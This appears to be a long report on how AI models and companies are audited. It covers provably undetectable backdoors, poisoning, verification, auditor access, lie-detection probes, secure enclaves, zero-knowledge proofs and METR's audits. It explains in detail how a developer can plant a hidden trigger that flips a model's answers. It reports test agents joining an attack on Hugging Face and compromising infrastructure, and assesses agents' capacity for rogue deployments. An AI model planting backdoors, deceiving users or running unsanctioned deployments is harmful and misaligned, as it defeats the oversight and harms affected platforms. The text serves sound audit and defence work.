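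Auditors may need these tools before researchers settle the dispute. Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand networks fully to more immediate safety work (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason it gives is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An auditor who reads only the model's written reasoning could therefore miss more of what led to a decision than with earlier models. A certificate based on internal inspection should at least state which tools the auditor used and how often they found planted problems. Without this information, a claim that "no deceptive features were found" means little.

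### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

Better tools would still miss some hidden behaviours. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a dishonest developer can give certain models a backdoor that no efficient method can detect. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a loan-approval model. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

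The paper has two main results, each showing how to hide a backdoor from a different kind of auditor. One works against auditors with black-box access and applies to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. The developer adds a signature check alongside the original model. If part of an input is a valid signature for the rest, the check overrides the model's answer.

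The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Under that assumption, an auditor without the key cannot efficiently find a single input on which the altered model behaves differently from the original, even with access to the weights. However, the developer does not try to hide the signature check itself, so an auditor who examines the weights might discover the backdoor without being able to trigger it.

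Random testing would almost certainly miss this backdoor. If a random input has a 1 in 2^128 chance of carrying a valid signature, an auditor who had tried a billion inputs a second since the Big Bang would have had about one chance in a trillion of finding one. The auditor could correctly conclude from the rule of three that the trigger is extremely rare in random inputs, but this gives no protection against an attacker with the key, who doesn't choose inputs at random.

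The other result is stronger because the auditor can't even tell that a backdoor exists, despite having the weights and the training data. Its conditions are much narrower:

1. The network has one hidden layer. Random numbers fix that layer's weights, and training adjusts only the output layer.
2. The developer follows the agreed training method on the agreed data, but secretly chooses the numbers that are supposed to be random.
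3. The auditor can use any method whose running time doesn't grow explosively with the size of the network.
4. Certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are as hard as designers of quantum-resistant encryption assume.

The network's answer for an input x is the sign, plus or minus, of

Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

where the g's and b's are the random numbers and the w's come from training. The developer picks the g's so that, for a secret key k, each gᵢ · k is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to the input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, and because cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign. The sum changes sign too, so the model reverses its answer. Without k, telling these g's from ordinary random numbers is as hard as the lattice problems. This backdoor has one weakness that the signature version lacks: anyone who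 sees how the developer altered one input can work out the key and use it on others.

Goldwasser and colleagues built a similar backdoor for another simple type of network, under a different assumption. They did not prove that the same is possible for deep networks whose layers are all trained, which include every modern language model. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues extended the idea to modern image classifiers, but they only conjectured that their backdoors are undetectable.

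The theorem means that an auditor can't promise that inspecting a model's weights will reveal every backdoor a developer might plant. The auditor can still certify that named methods found no backdoors of the kinds they can detect. The theorem matters less for an AAL-2 audit, which assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor, than for an AAL-4 audit for a treaty between rivals, which has to allow for a developer that would plant such a backdoor, or an employee who would do so without the company's knowledge. The proof concerns a deliberate attacker with a key, so it doesn't show that an aim a model picks up in ordinary training would be equally hard to find.

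### Controlling the training

An auditor who can't find a backdoor in a finished model may be able to stop the developer from planting it. The stronger construction depends on tampered random numbers, so the auditor could supply the random numbers instead, or several servers could generate them jointly, which works as long as at least one server is honest. The training records proposed by Choi and colleagues, which derive a model's starting weights from a hash of its data, have a similar effect. The auditor also needs proof that the developer ran the agreed training method.

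Goldwasser and colleagues warn that this solves the problem only when the developer supplies just computing power. The problem is much harder when the developer also supplies the expertise, as AI companies do. A company that chooses the data and designs the training method can put a backdoor in either, and a perfect record would show only that the company had followed its own plan.

An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, in the simplest case by adding inputs with false labels, but this method has a theoretical weakness. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that if the attacker's trigger rule enters the training only through those labels, the rule can't have the protection of a cryptographic key. An auditor with the weights and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the model had can repeat the training and learn the same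 rule, because the model also had to learn it from examples.

Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights fit the proof. With an easy secret rule, the attacker's success and the auditor's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. With a cryptographically hard rule, both stayed at chance. The result could help investigators who have collected examples of the trigger after an attack. But an auditor normally has no such examples, so the result provides no way to check whether an apparently clean model has a backdoor.

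### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An auditor could also require the developer to treat every model as if it had a backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how to remove backdoors without detecting them, and compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. The method avoids giving the model the exact input that an attacker may have prepared.

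Suppose a program P adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers for a random 15 percent of inputs. To add 7 and 5, the user picks a random number, say 40, and asks P for 7 + 40 = 47 and 5 − 40 = 65 (modulo 100). The user then asks P to add 47 and 65, which gives 112, or 12 modulo 100. The random number cancels out, so the answer is right if all three steps are right. Each step fails at most 15 percent of the time, so the whole calculation fails at most 45 percent of the time. Repeating it with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

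This works because addition has a known structure that lets the user turn one question into several random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for tasks where the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain other functions, including shallow decision trees. They make assumptions about the task but none about the model, so the guarantee holds however well the developer hid the backdoor. Nobody knows a comparable structure for conversation, so an auditor can't break a request for medical advice into random requests whose answers combine into the right one.

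Two simpler treatments have known limits. One is to train the model a little further in the hope of disrupting the backdoor, but the 2022 paper proves that a developer can convert any neural network into a slightly deeper one that behaves identically and doesn't change under standard further training. The other is to add random noise to each input and average the model's outputs, which removes a backdoor if the noise is large compared with the attacker's changes to the input. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make larger changes, and too much noise ruins the model's ordinary answers.

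### Formal verification

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precise requirement for every allowed input. It could rule out a backdoor without finding the trigger, because the proof covers every allowed input, including any trigger.

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs. For example, suppose a neuron receives two numbers, x and y, both between 0 and 1, and outputs the larger of 0 and 2x − y. Since 2x − y can only range from −1 to 2, the output always lies between 0 and 2. A verification program can pass such ranges from layer to layer. The ranges often become too wide to be useful, so the program splits the problem into cases according to whether each neuron's output is zero or positive.

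In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used a method based on such splitting to check small networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 neurons and took five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. The researchers proved that certain networks never report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. They also found inputs that violated other requirements. They proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that the running time of every known method grows exponentially in the worst case. A network with 300 neurons can have up to 2^300 (about 10^90) cases, although a good program can rule out most of them in large groups.

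The theorem about backdoors also limits how well an efficient verifier can check that a network resists small changes to its input. Suppose an ideal training method always produced networks whose answers never changed when someone altered the input slightly. For the simple networks covered by the stronger proof, a dishonest developer could make a backdoored version that no efficient method can distinguish from an honest one, even though slightly altering any input can change its answer. An efficient verifier that approved the honest networks and never approved a vulnerable one would distinguish them, so such a verifier can't exist. A verifier could still avoid approving vulnerable networks if it were very slow or refused to approve most of the honest ones.

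Even with a faster verifier, an auditor would still need a precisely defined requirement to prove about a large language model. "Straight ahead and approaching" can be defined as a range of distances, angles and speeds, but no formula picks out all the ways of asking for help with a cyberattack, including those that use slang, code or a fictional story. The auditor could replace "harmful" with "scores above 0.5 on this classifier". A proof would then show that the model never produces a reply that the classifier rejects, but the model could still produce harmful replies that the classifier misses.

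Precise requirements are easier to write for the software around a model. For example, engineers can define exactly which network connections are covered by the requirement "The agent cannot send data to any address outside this list." If they proved that the system meets this requirement, it would hold whatever the model tried to do, even if the agent had a hidden aim or an undetectable backdoor, as long as the hardware and the rest of the system behaved as the proof assumes. The agent could still send something harmful to an address on the list.

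## How much access auditors need, and how secrets are protected

An auditor needs a model's activations or weights to run a probe or search for a hidden aim, but developers have reasons to withhold them. A frontier model's weights are very expensive to produce but cheap to copy. The training data may include personal information. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* calls the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property behind a commercial system.

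Even a public interface exposes some information about a model. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used a model's interface to work out some of its characteristics, extract training data or train an imitation of it. A developer that allows any outside testing therefore already accepts some risk, and the dispute is about how much more it should accept.

### The case for and against outside testing

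With black-box access, an auditor can use one standard procedure on every model with the same kinds of input and output, even after a developer changes the model's design. This makes results easier to compare between companies. The auditor can also test situations that have not yet arisen, and the developer doesn't have to reveal how the model works. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* acknowledges that such tests can't show everything, such as what the developers intended, which often matters in court.

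*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argues that auditors who see only final replies can't test a model separately from its filters, so they can't tell a harmless model from a dangerous one behind a good filter. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking a language model to explain an answer helps little, because its explanation often doesn't match how it reached the answer.

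The paper gives the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. Black-box tests can reveal flattery, but finding none is weak evidence that the model doesn't flatter. With access to the model's activations, an auditor could train a probe to tell whether a user has revealed conservative or liberal views. If the probe fails, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander to either side. This is stronger evidence than finding no flattery in black-box tests, although a better probe might still succeed.

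Both papers accept that some audits need more than a model's outputs, but they differ mainly on how much access should be the default. One starts with black-box access and adds more when a particular claim requires it, while the other recommends deeper access for any audit meant to be thorough. Neither measured how much an audit improves with each increase in access.

### Three audits with different resources

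In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues measured how much access auditors need for three kinds of audit. For each kind, they trained a detector, a small neural network, to do the auditor's job. They varied the detector's size, how much of the model it could access and how many queries it could use, and ran every combination 64 times.

In one task, the detector estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a hiring model recommends 60 percent of one group and 45 percent of the other, the gap is 0.15. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes for this task.

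In another, the detector looked for manipulated answers. Suppose an auditor submits a loan application that the model would reject. A dishonest developer could run a similar application that the model accepts, and report that answer instead. The researchers simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers.

The last task was to spot lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. A hidden instruction told the model to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model got the statement wrong with this instruction but right without it.

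For the last two tasks, the researchers scored detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen lie (or manipulated answer) as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer. Random guessing would again score 0.5.

| Task | Effect of more access | Effect of more queries | Effect of a larger detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | Cuts the error by 0.01 to 0.03 | Cuts the error by 0.04 to 0.10, if the detector is large enough | Cuts the error by 0.02 to 0.10 |
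| Manipulated answers | Raises AUROC from 0.50 to about 0.7 on average | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
| Lies | First visible hidden layer adds about 0.13 to AUROC, and each further layer 0.01 or less | Adds about 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 |

A fairness gap is a difference between two averages of a model's outputs, so the outputs contain what the auditor needs. A company that won't open its model to a fairness auditor could offer more queries instead without weakening the audit much. More queries don't help an auditor detect manipulated answers, because a "yes" or "no" looks the same whichever application produced it. Detectors that saw only the answers stayed at chance however many they had. Activations carry traces of the real input, and access to the layer nearest the input still improved detection by 0.05, though that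 layer is the hardest to justify opening if a company wants to reveal as little as possible.

For detecting lies, more queries could partly replace access to a model's hidden layers. Detectors given 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers scored 0.90, slightly less than the 0.92 of detectors given 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. Detectors given 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.98. The benefit of access also varied between models. Detectors given only the text scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, so a rule about access that suits one model may be too strict or too lax for another.

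The detectors did much worse on kinds of lie they had not seen in training. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, meaning they ranked about a third of pairs the wrong way round. They did no better than guessing on new lies in which a model changed its answer under pressure from the situation, scoring 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, and seeing more of the model's internals made them worse. More examples of the original kind of lie also tended to lower the scores slightly. The detectors had probably learned features of that one kind of lie, so an auditor who reports a score of 0.99 should say which kinds of lie it covers.

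The experiments did not test the hardest cases. The classifiers had five inputs and fewer than 60 neurons, so the results for fairness and manipulation may not hold for language models. The simulated developer passed on real activations from the wrong input and never tried to forge matching ones. In the main lie test, a detector could have picked up traces of the instruction to deceive, but a model that lied to protect its own aim would have no such instruction. The auditors also couldn't retrain the models or search their training data, so the small benefit from deeper layers does not show how much retraining would help. Retraining was the most useful method in the sandbagging game.

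### Inspecting on the developer's terms

The simplest way to give an auditor deep access without releasing the weights is to have the auditor work at the company. The auditor works in a clean room, a closed workspace with the company's computers, and can examine the model freely but take away only what the company has cleared. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* compares this to nuclear inspection, where the IAEA employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Confidentiality agreements and rules on conflicts of interest already bind financial auditors. The paper adds that a company's own staff may be more likely than auditors to take secrets to a competitor, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

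A clean room protects the company better than it protects the audit. The company supplies the computers, can watch what the auditor does, and decides what the auditor may take away. Someone who checks the auditor's notes for trade secrets can also remove an embarrassing finding. An independent referee could settle disputes over what to remove, and the contract could let the auditor state publicly that the company had withheld something. Working on the premises also doesn't guarantee access to the model. When METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating an attack by OpenAI's agents, its staff could not query the main model involved, according to Goyal and colleagues.

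A company can instead let auditors run their analyses remotely. They might develop their code on a mock model, a stand-in that accepts the same commands, and submit it to run on the real one. The company then has to decide which results are safe to return, and this is harder than it looks. Suppose one step in the model turns a list of n activations, h, into another list, y, using a table of weights W:

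y = Wh

An auditor who sees both lists for n sufficiently different inputs can solve these equations for W. Two requests that look harmless separately can therefore reveal weights when combined. By contrast, a small sample of the weights might reveal almost nothing useful.

### Keeping the test from the developer

Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret. A developer that sees the questions can train the next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the test then measures memory. Suppose a model can answer 60 percent of the questions on a 1,000-question test without having seen them. If it has seen 200 of them and gets all of those right, it will answer about 480 of the other 800 correctly and score 68 percent. In a safety test, a model might learn to refuse the exact requests on the list and still comply with similar ones.

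*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence that roughly half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test questions. It also cites research showing that leaks inflate larger models' scores more than smaller models'. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) uses the term "mutual privacy" for protecting both the developer's secrets and the auditor's.

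Until recently, either the auditor or the developer always had to risk exposing its secrets. Developers can promise not to log or train on an auditor's requests, but the auditor has to trust that promise. Sending the weights to the auditor would keep the requests private, but the developer would then have to trust the auditor not to leak or misuse the weights.

### Testing inside a secure enclave

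A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, encrypts everything in its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Attestation shows outsiders which software the enclave is running. If a developer and an auditor both trust that software, they can put the model and the test inside, and neither has to show its secrets to the other.

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has organised trials of this method. The table shows the full procedure as *Double Blind Evals* describes it.

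| Step | What the developer can see | What the auditor can see |
|---|---|---|
| Each side may offer a mock version of its material | Invented test questions | A stand-in model |
| One side starts the enclave, and both check its signed record | Which software is running | Which software is running |
| Each side uploads its material in encrypted form | Its own weights and code | Its own questions and code |
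| Each side reviews the other's code | The auditor's code, except hidden parts | The developer's code, except hidden parts |
| Both approve, and the enclave runs the test | Nothing new | Nothing new |
| The enclave releases the results | Results, if the two sides agreed to this | Results, if the two sides agreed to this |

The side that starts the enclave can also switch it off, but has no other special powers.

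The hidden code could copy the questions and send them out. To prevent this, the two sides agree on a list of basic operations that can't transmit data, such as adding two tables of numbers. Software then checks that the hidden code uses only these operations. The auditor knows that the questions can't leak, but doesn't learn how the code works.

OpenMined first tried an enclave with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) in 2024. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the public model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset for the institute's secret tests. A researcher wrote the test using mock versions of both, and the two organisations reviewed and approved the code. The enclave sent the results only to the researcher and then shut down. The process took 28 minutes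 and 3 seconds. Moving the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and agreeing on what to run took most of the rest. The researcher could see the model's full design, which a company would normally want to hide. OpenMined also acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial protected no real secrets.

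Pilot evaluations in 2026 used an enclave to protect both a commercial model's weights and the evaluators' private test questions. Google DeepMind supplied the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which is small. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit where Brundage works, tested it with questions that no model had processed before. The questions came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the consortium MLCommons, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private questions. Neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or the replies, according to Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, and OpenMined's account.

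These protections had gaps. *Double Blind Evals*, whose authors include staff of the organisations involved, discloses that Gemini relied on some of Google's private code, which would have taken too much work to replace. AVERI went ahead knowing that it could not inspect all of this code or restrict it to the agreed operations. Google's services also signed and verified the enclave's record.

Those gaps matter because Google, which was not supposed to see the questions, both owned the model and provided the cloud. Data in an enclave normally stays secret unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer conspire. The pilot therefore gave AVERI good protection against an accidental leak into training data, but weaker protection against a determined attempt by Google to read the questions. An auditor could improve on this by using another company's cloud and an independent verifier, though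 the developer would then have to trust that cloud with its weights.

Faulty software can also undo the protection. The security firm Trail of Bits found 28 problems, eight of them serious, in an enclave system that WhatsApp had built for private AI features. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes configuration files that the system loaded after fingerprinting its software. A malicious insider at Meta could have used these files to run harmful code without changing the fingerprint.

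Enclaves slow computing by less than 5 percent, but the 2026 pilot used a machine with a single H100 chip. A frontier model would need many connected chips, and the timing of signals between them might reveal something about the model's design. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

Even a perfect enclave would leave two ways to mislead the public. The model inside might not be the one that customers use, so the auditor would still need to check that the weights of the two match. A developer could also submit many versions and publicise the best result. *Double Blind Evals* cites a company that tested 27 private versions of its model on a public leaderboard and published the top score. The auditor can prevent this by limiting the number of attempts or publishing all of them.

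### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could publish a cryptographic commitment to its model's weights, which binds it to those weights without disclosing them. It could then prove, for example, that the committed model chose a particular word to follow a given text. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip manufacturer.

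Checking a calculation can be much easier than repeating it. Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose the developer states that A × B = C, where each table has n rows and n columns. The checker picks a random column of numbers, r, and tests whether

A(Br) = Cr

This check takes about 3n² multiplications, while multiplying A by B in the ordinary way takes n³, which is over 3,000 times as many when n = 10,000. If the arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by a prime number p, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p, which is less than one in a billion for the primes in common use. The checker must see the tables to run this simple check, but zero-knowledge systems run related checks on committed tables that stay hidden.

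Producing the proof takes the most computation. zkLLM needed 388 seconds to produce one proof for a model with 7 billion weights, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). In November 2026, Anthropic announced a much faster system, FlashProve, in *Progress on provable inference for large language models*. It works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion weights but uses only about 16 billion of them for each token.

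Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports that FlashProve handles about 111 tokens a second on one H100 when it proves 24 passages together. A 1,024-token passage therefore takes about 9 seconds of chip time, and its proof is about 18.8 megabytes. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, reports that proving takes 71 to 93 times the chip time that an efficient server needs to read the same text. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives a range of 70 to 95 times.

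Proving every reply would take too much computation, but proving a sample is feasible. Proofs for 300 randomly chosen passages would take about 45 minutes on one chip. By default, each proof checks only the one token that follows the passage, and a substitute model might well choose the same token. FlashProve can also check every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. It doesn't check the random choice of words that most services use.

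Solberg's own system, Sable, proves whole replies, including the random choices. Proving 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights took 92.5 seconds and cost about 6.4 cents. But Sable is not zero-knowledge, so each proof reveals a little about the calculation, and Solberg estimates that secret weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. It is therefore meant for models whose weights are already public, where an auditor could also repeat the calculation.

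Both systems prove statements about an altered copy of the model. Proofs need exact whole-number arithmetic, but companies run their models with rounded decimals. Solberg reports that Sable's whole-number version and the original chose different top words at 13.7 percent of positions in a standard text. For FlashProve, the figures were 6.8 and 9.4 percent on two sets of text. The proof applies to the model customers use only if the company serves them the whole-number version.

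Song proposes to prove randomly chosen pieces of the original calculation instead, allowing for rounding errors. The company could then serve its model unchanged. So far Song has reported a full-scale proof only for a model with 0.6 billion weights, and that proof took about 450 seconds. The default settings would let a company skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the words, without failing the check. Lowering that limit to 10 percent would take about 6.6 times as many samples.

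Proofs about training are at an earlier stage. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of up to 130.6 seconds for models with up to 13 billion weights. However, this was for a challenge of only 512 tokens, whereas developers train frontier models on trillions.

Zero-knowledge proofs don't keep the auditor's questions secret, because the developer has to run the model on each question to produce the proof. The auditor can reveal the questions after the developer has committed to its weights, which stops the developer from training that model on them. But the developer has then seen the questions, so the auditor needs new ones for the next model.

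## How audits of AI companies have been carried out

A proof can establish which model wrote a reply, but an AI company can also cause harm through models and agents that customers never use. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of AI agents, some based on an internal model. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Even a thorough audit of OpenAI's public chatbot would not have covered those agents.

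Security and release decisions also create risk. A thief may copy poorly guarded model weights, or a manager may approve a launch before the testers finish. Someone auditing the company therefore has to find out what people decided, what they knew at the time and whether they followed their own rules.

### Checking what a company did

Suppose a company's policy requires a test for dangerous capabilities before every release. The company made 40 releases last year and skipped the test for two of them. An auditor who checks 10 releases at random will miss both with probability

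(30 × 29) / (40 × 39) ≈ 56 percent

Even a random sample of 30 has a 6 percent chance of missing both. With so few decisions, the auditor should read the record of every one and sample only events that number in the thousands, such as log-ins to the servers that hold the weights.

The list of 40 may also be incomplete, because a launch that nobody approved would have no approval record. To find such launches, the auditor can start from a record kept for other purposes, such as the log of which model version each server was running, and check that each version was approved.

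Records rarely explain why a manager overruled an objection, so auditors also interview staff. They should interview people separately, since several people who have agreed on a story beforehand provide little more evidence than one. The auditor might ask an engineer, a safety researcher and a manager when each first saw a worrying test result, then compare their answers with the date on the file. If the manager approved the launch on Tuesday but the researcher remembers getting the result on Thursday, the manager may have approved it without seeing the result, which the auditor would not have suspected from the approval form alone. Staff will probably speak more freely if the company doesn't learn who said what, but anonymity is hard to protect when only three people worked on the test.

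Auditors can check the company's own test results by repeating some of the tests with the same settings. Suppose the company reports 12 failures in 400 independent runs. If the auditor gets 17, chance could easily explain the difference. A result of 30 would probably not be due to chance, which would produce a gap that large less than 1 percent of the time, so the auditor would look for a difference in the model version, the tools or the grading.

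An auditor can compare policy with practice by taking a rule and asking what evidence there should be if people followed it. For example, if two people have to approve any access to the weights, every entry in the access log should show two approvers.

A company may refuse to show the auditor something. Suppose that one company in ten has a serious problem recorded in a certain file. Companies with the problem refuse access 80 percent of the time, and the others refuse 20 percent of the time because the file contains trade secrets. After a refusal, the chance of a problem rises from 10 percent to

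(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31 percent

That is too weak to report as misconduct, but the auditor shouldn't certify any claim that depends on the file. Similarly, financial auditors qualify their opinion or decline to give one when a company withholds evidence they need.

### Four companies in one month

METR has carried out most of the well-documented audits of AI companies so far. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), it is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though it accepts free use of their models.

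METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any person's knowledge or permission. Between February 16 and March 16, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers). The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how fast they were improving, and how staff used and monitored them.

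METR sorted the evidence into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would let them succeed). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring.

METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need the companies' approval. The companies received a draft one week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

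This was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements, which had required it to submit reports for approval, but it did not apply to all of METR's later work. In September, METR (2026) published an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 that Anthropic had been able to review and edit, although METR approved the final text. METR had access to the model for only 10 business days and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

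METR disclosed weaknesses in the terms of the four-company report. Any company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew, and can't draw the negative conclusions that a withdrawal might justify. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and some details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so a customer choosing among the four would learn little about which carries the most risk.

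### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also reviewed reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. For an early review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts, which lets a reviewer check whether the redactions hide a weak point in the argument. But METR acknowledged that its practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

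When Anthropic revises a report after criticism, readers may never learn what was wrong with the first version. METR dealt with this in its 2026 reviews by publishing one review of the report it had originally received and another that accounted for the changes. In May it recommended that readers use the original.

That May review covered the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. METR found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Besides the problems with the staff survey, METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The section also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

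METR would probably have disagreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low if it had seen only the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. An auditor who checked only the conclusion would have passed the section despite its inadequate argument. The argument matters more for certification because a company may reuse it for its next model, for which the conclusion could be false.

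METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out some of the evidence behind the section. This non-public evidence included internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen part of it through other work with Anthropic.

Anthropic's August report shows why an auditor needs both the private and the public version. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly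 two" would have told readers more.

An auditor looking only for false statements would have found nothing wrong with Anthropic's public statement, because a factor of 1.97 is less than two. But Chan and Huamani reported that METR had concluded the public report understated the acceleration overall.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR made this comparison during a larger assessment, published in November, of whether Anthropic's internal capabilities were growing faster than before and how much of the acceleration came from AI. The work at Anthropic ran from August 12 to October 29, took the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff and included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). By October, six METR employees had company equipment and workspace at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives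 Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

The evidence included measurements from different stages of training, the computing power used at each stage, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of this access as "unprecedented".

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade, and may not hold for messier work. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent.

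The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny reports that the index's growth rate was 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, so the interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3, and its staff disagreed on some points.

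Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't use it to resolve the question. Anthropic could remove any non-public information without METR's consent. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The withheld evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Readers know, for example, that METR found no bottleneck holding back progress, but they can't examine the analysis. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes the lack of a second opinion more serious.

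METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety work, but Anthropic cancelled that part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Any statement by Anthropic about that division is therefore unverified by METR, which readers know only because METR disclosed the cancellation.

METR also disclosed a conflict of interest. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

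Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Rapid progress can attract investors but also alarm regulators, so it isn't clear whether the company would have preferred a higher or lower estimate.

### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who was working for METR under contract. OpenAI originally planned for them to spend two days at its offices at the end of July. In their first report, they raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, so OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August. In their second report, they pointed out gaps in the data, and OpenAI provided a fuller set of transcripts for a third two-day visit.

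On the third visit, the investigators also learned that a term in the agents' messages, which they had taken for a phase of a project, was an agent's name. A report based on the first visit alone would have been less complete and probably less accurate, so an auditor's contract should allow for return visits.

The investigation covered seven agreed questions about events between June 26 and July 13. It did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, OpenAI's plans to prevent another attack, or a later incident in which agents compromised OpenAI's infrastructure. The findings therefore can't support a claim that OpenAI responded well.

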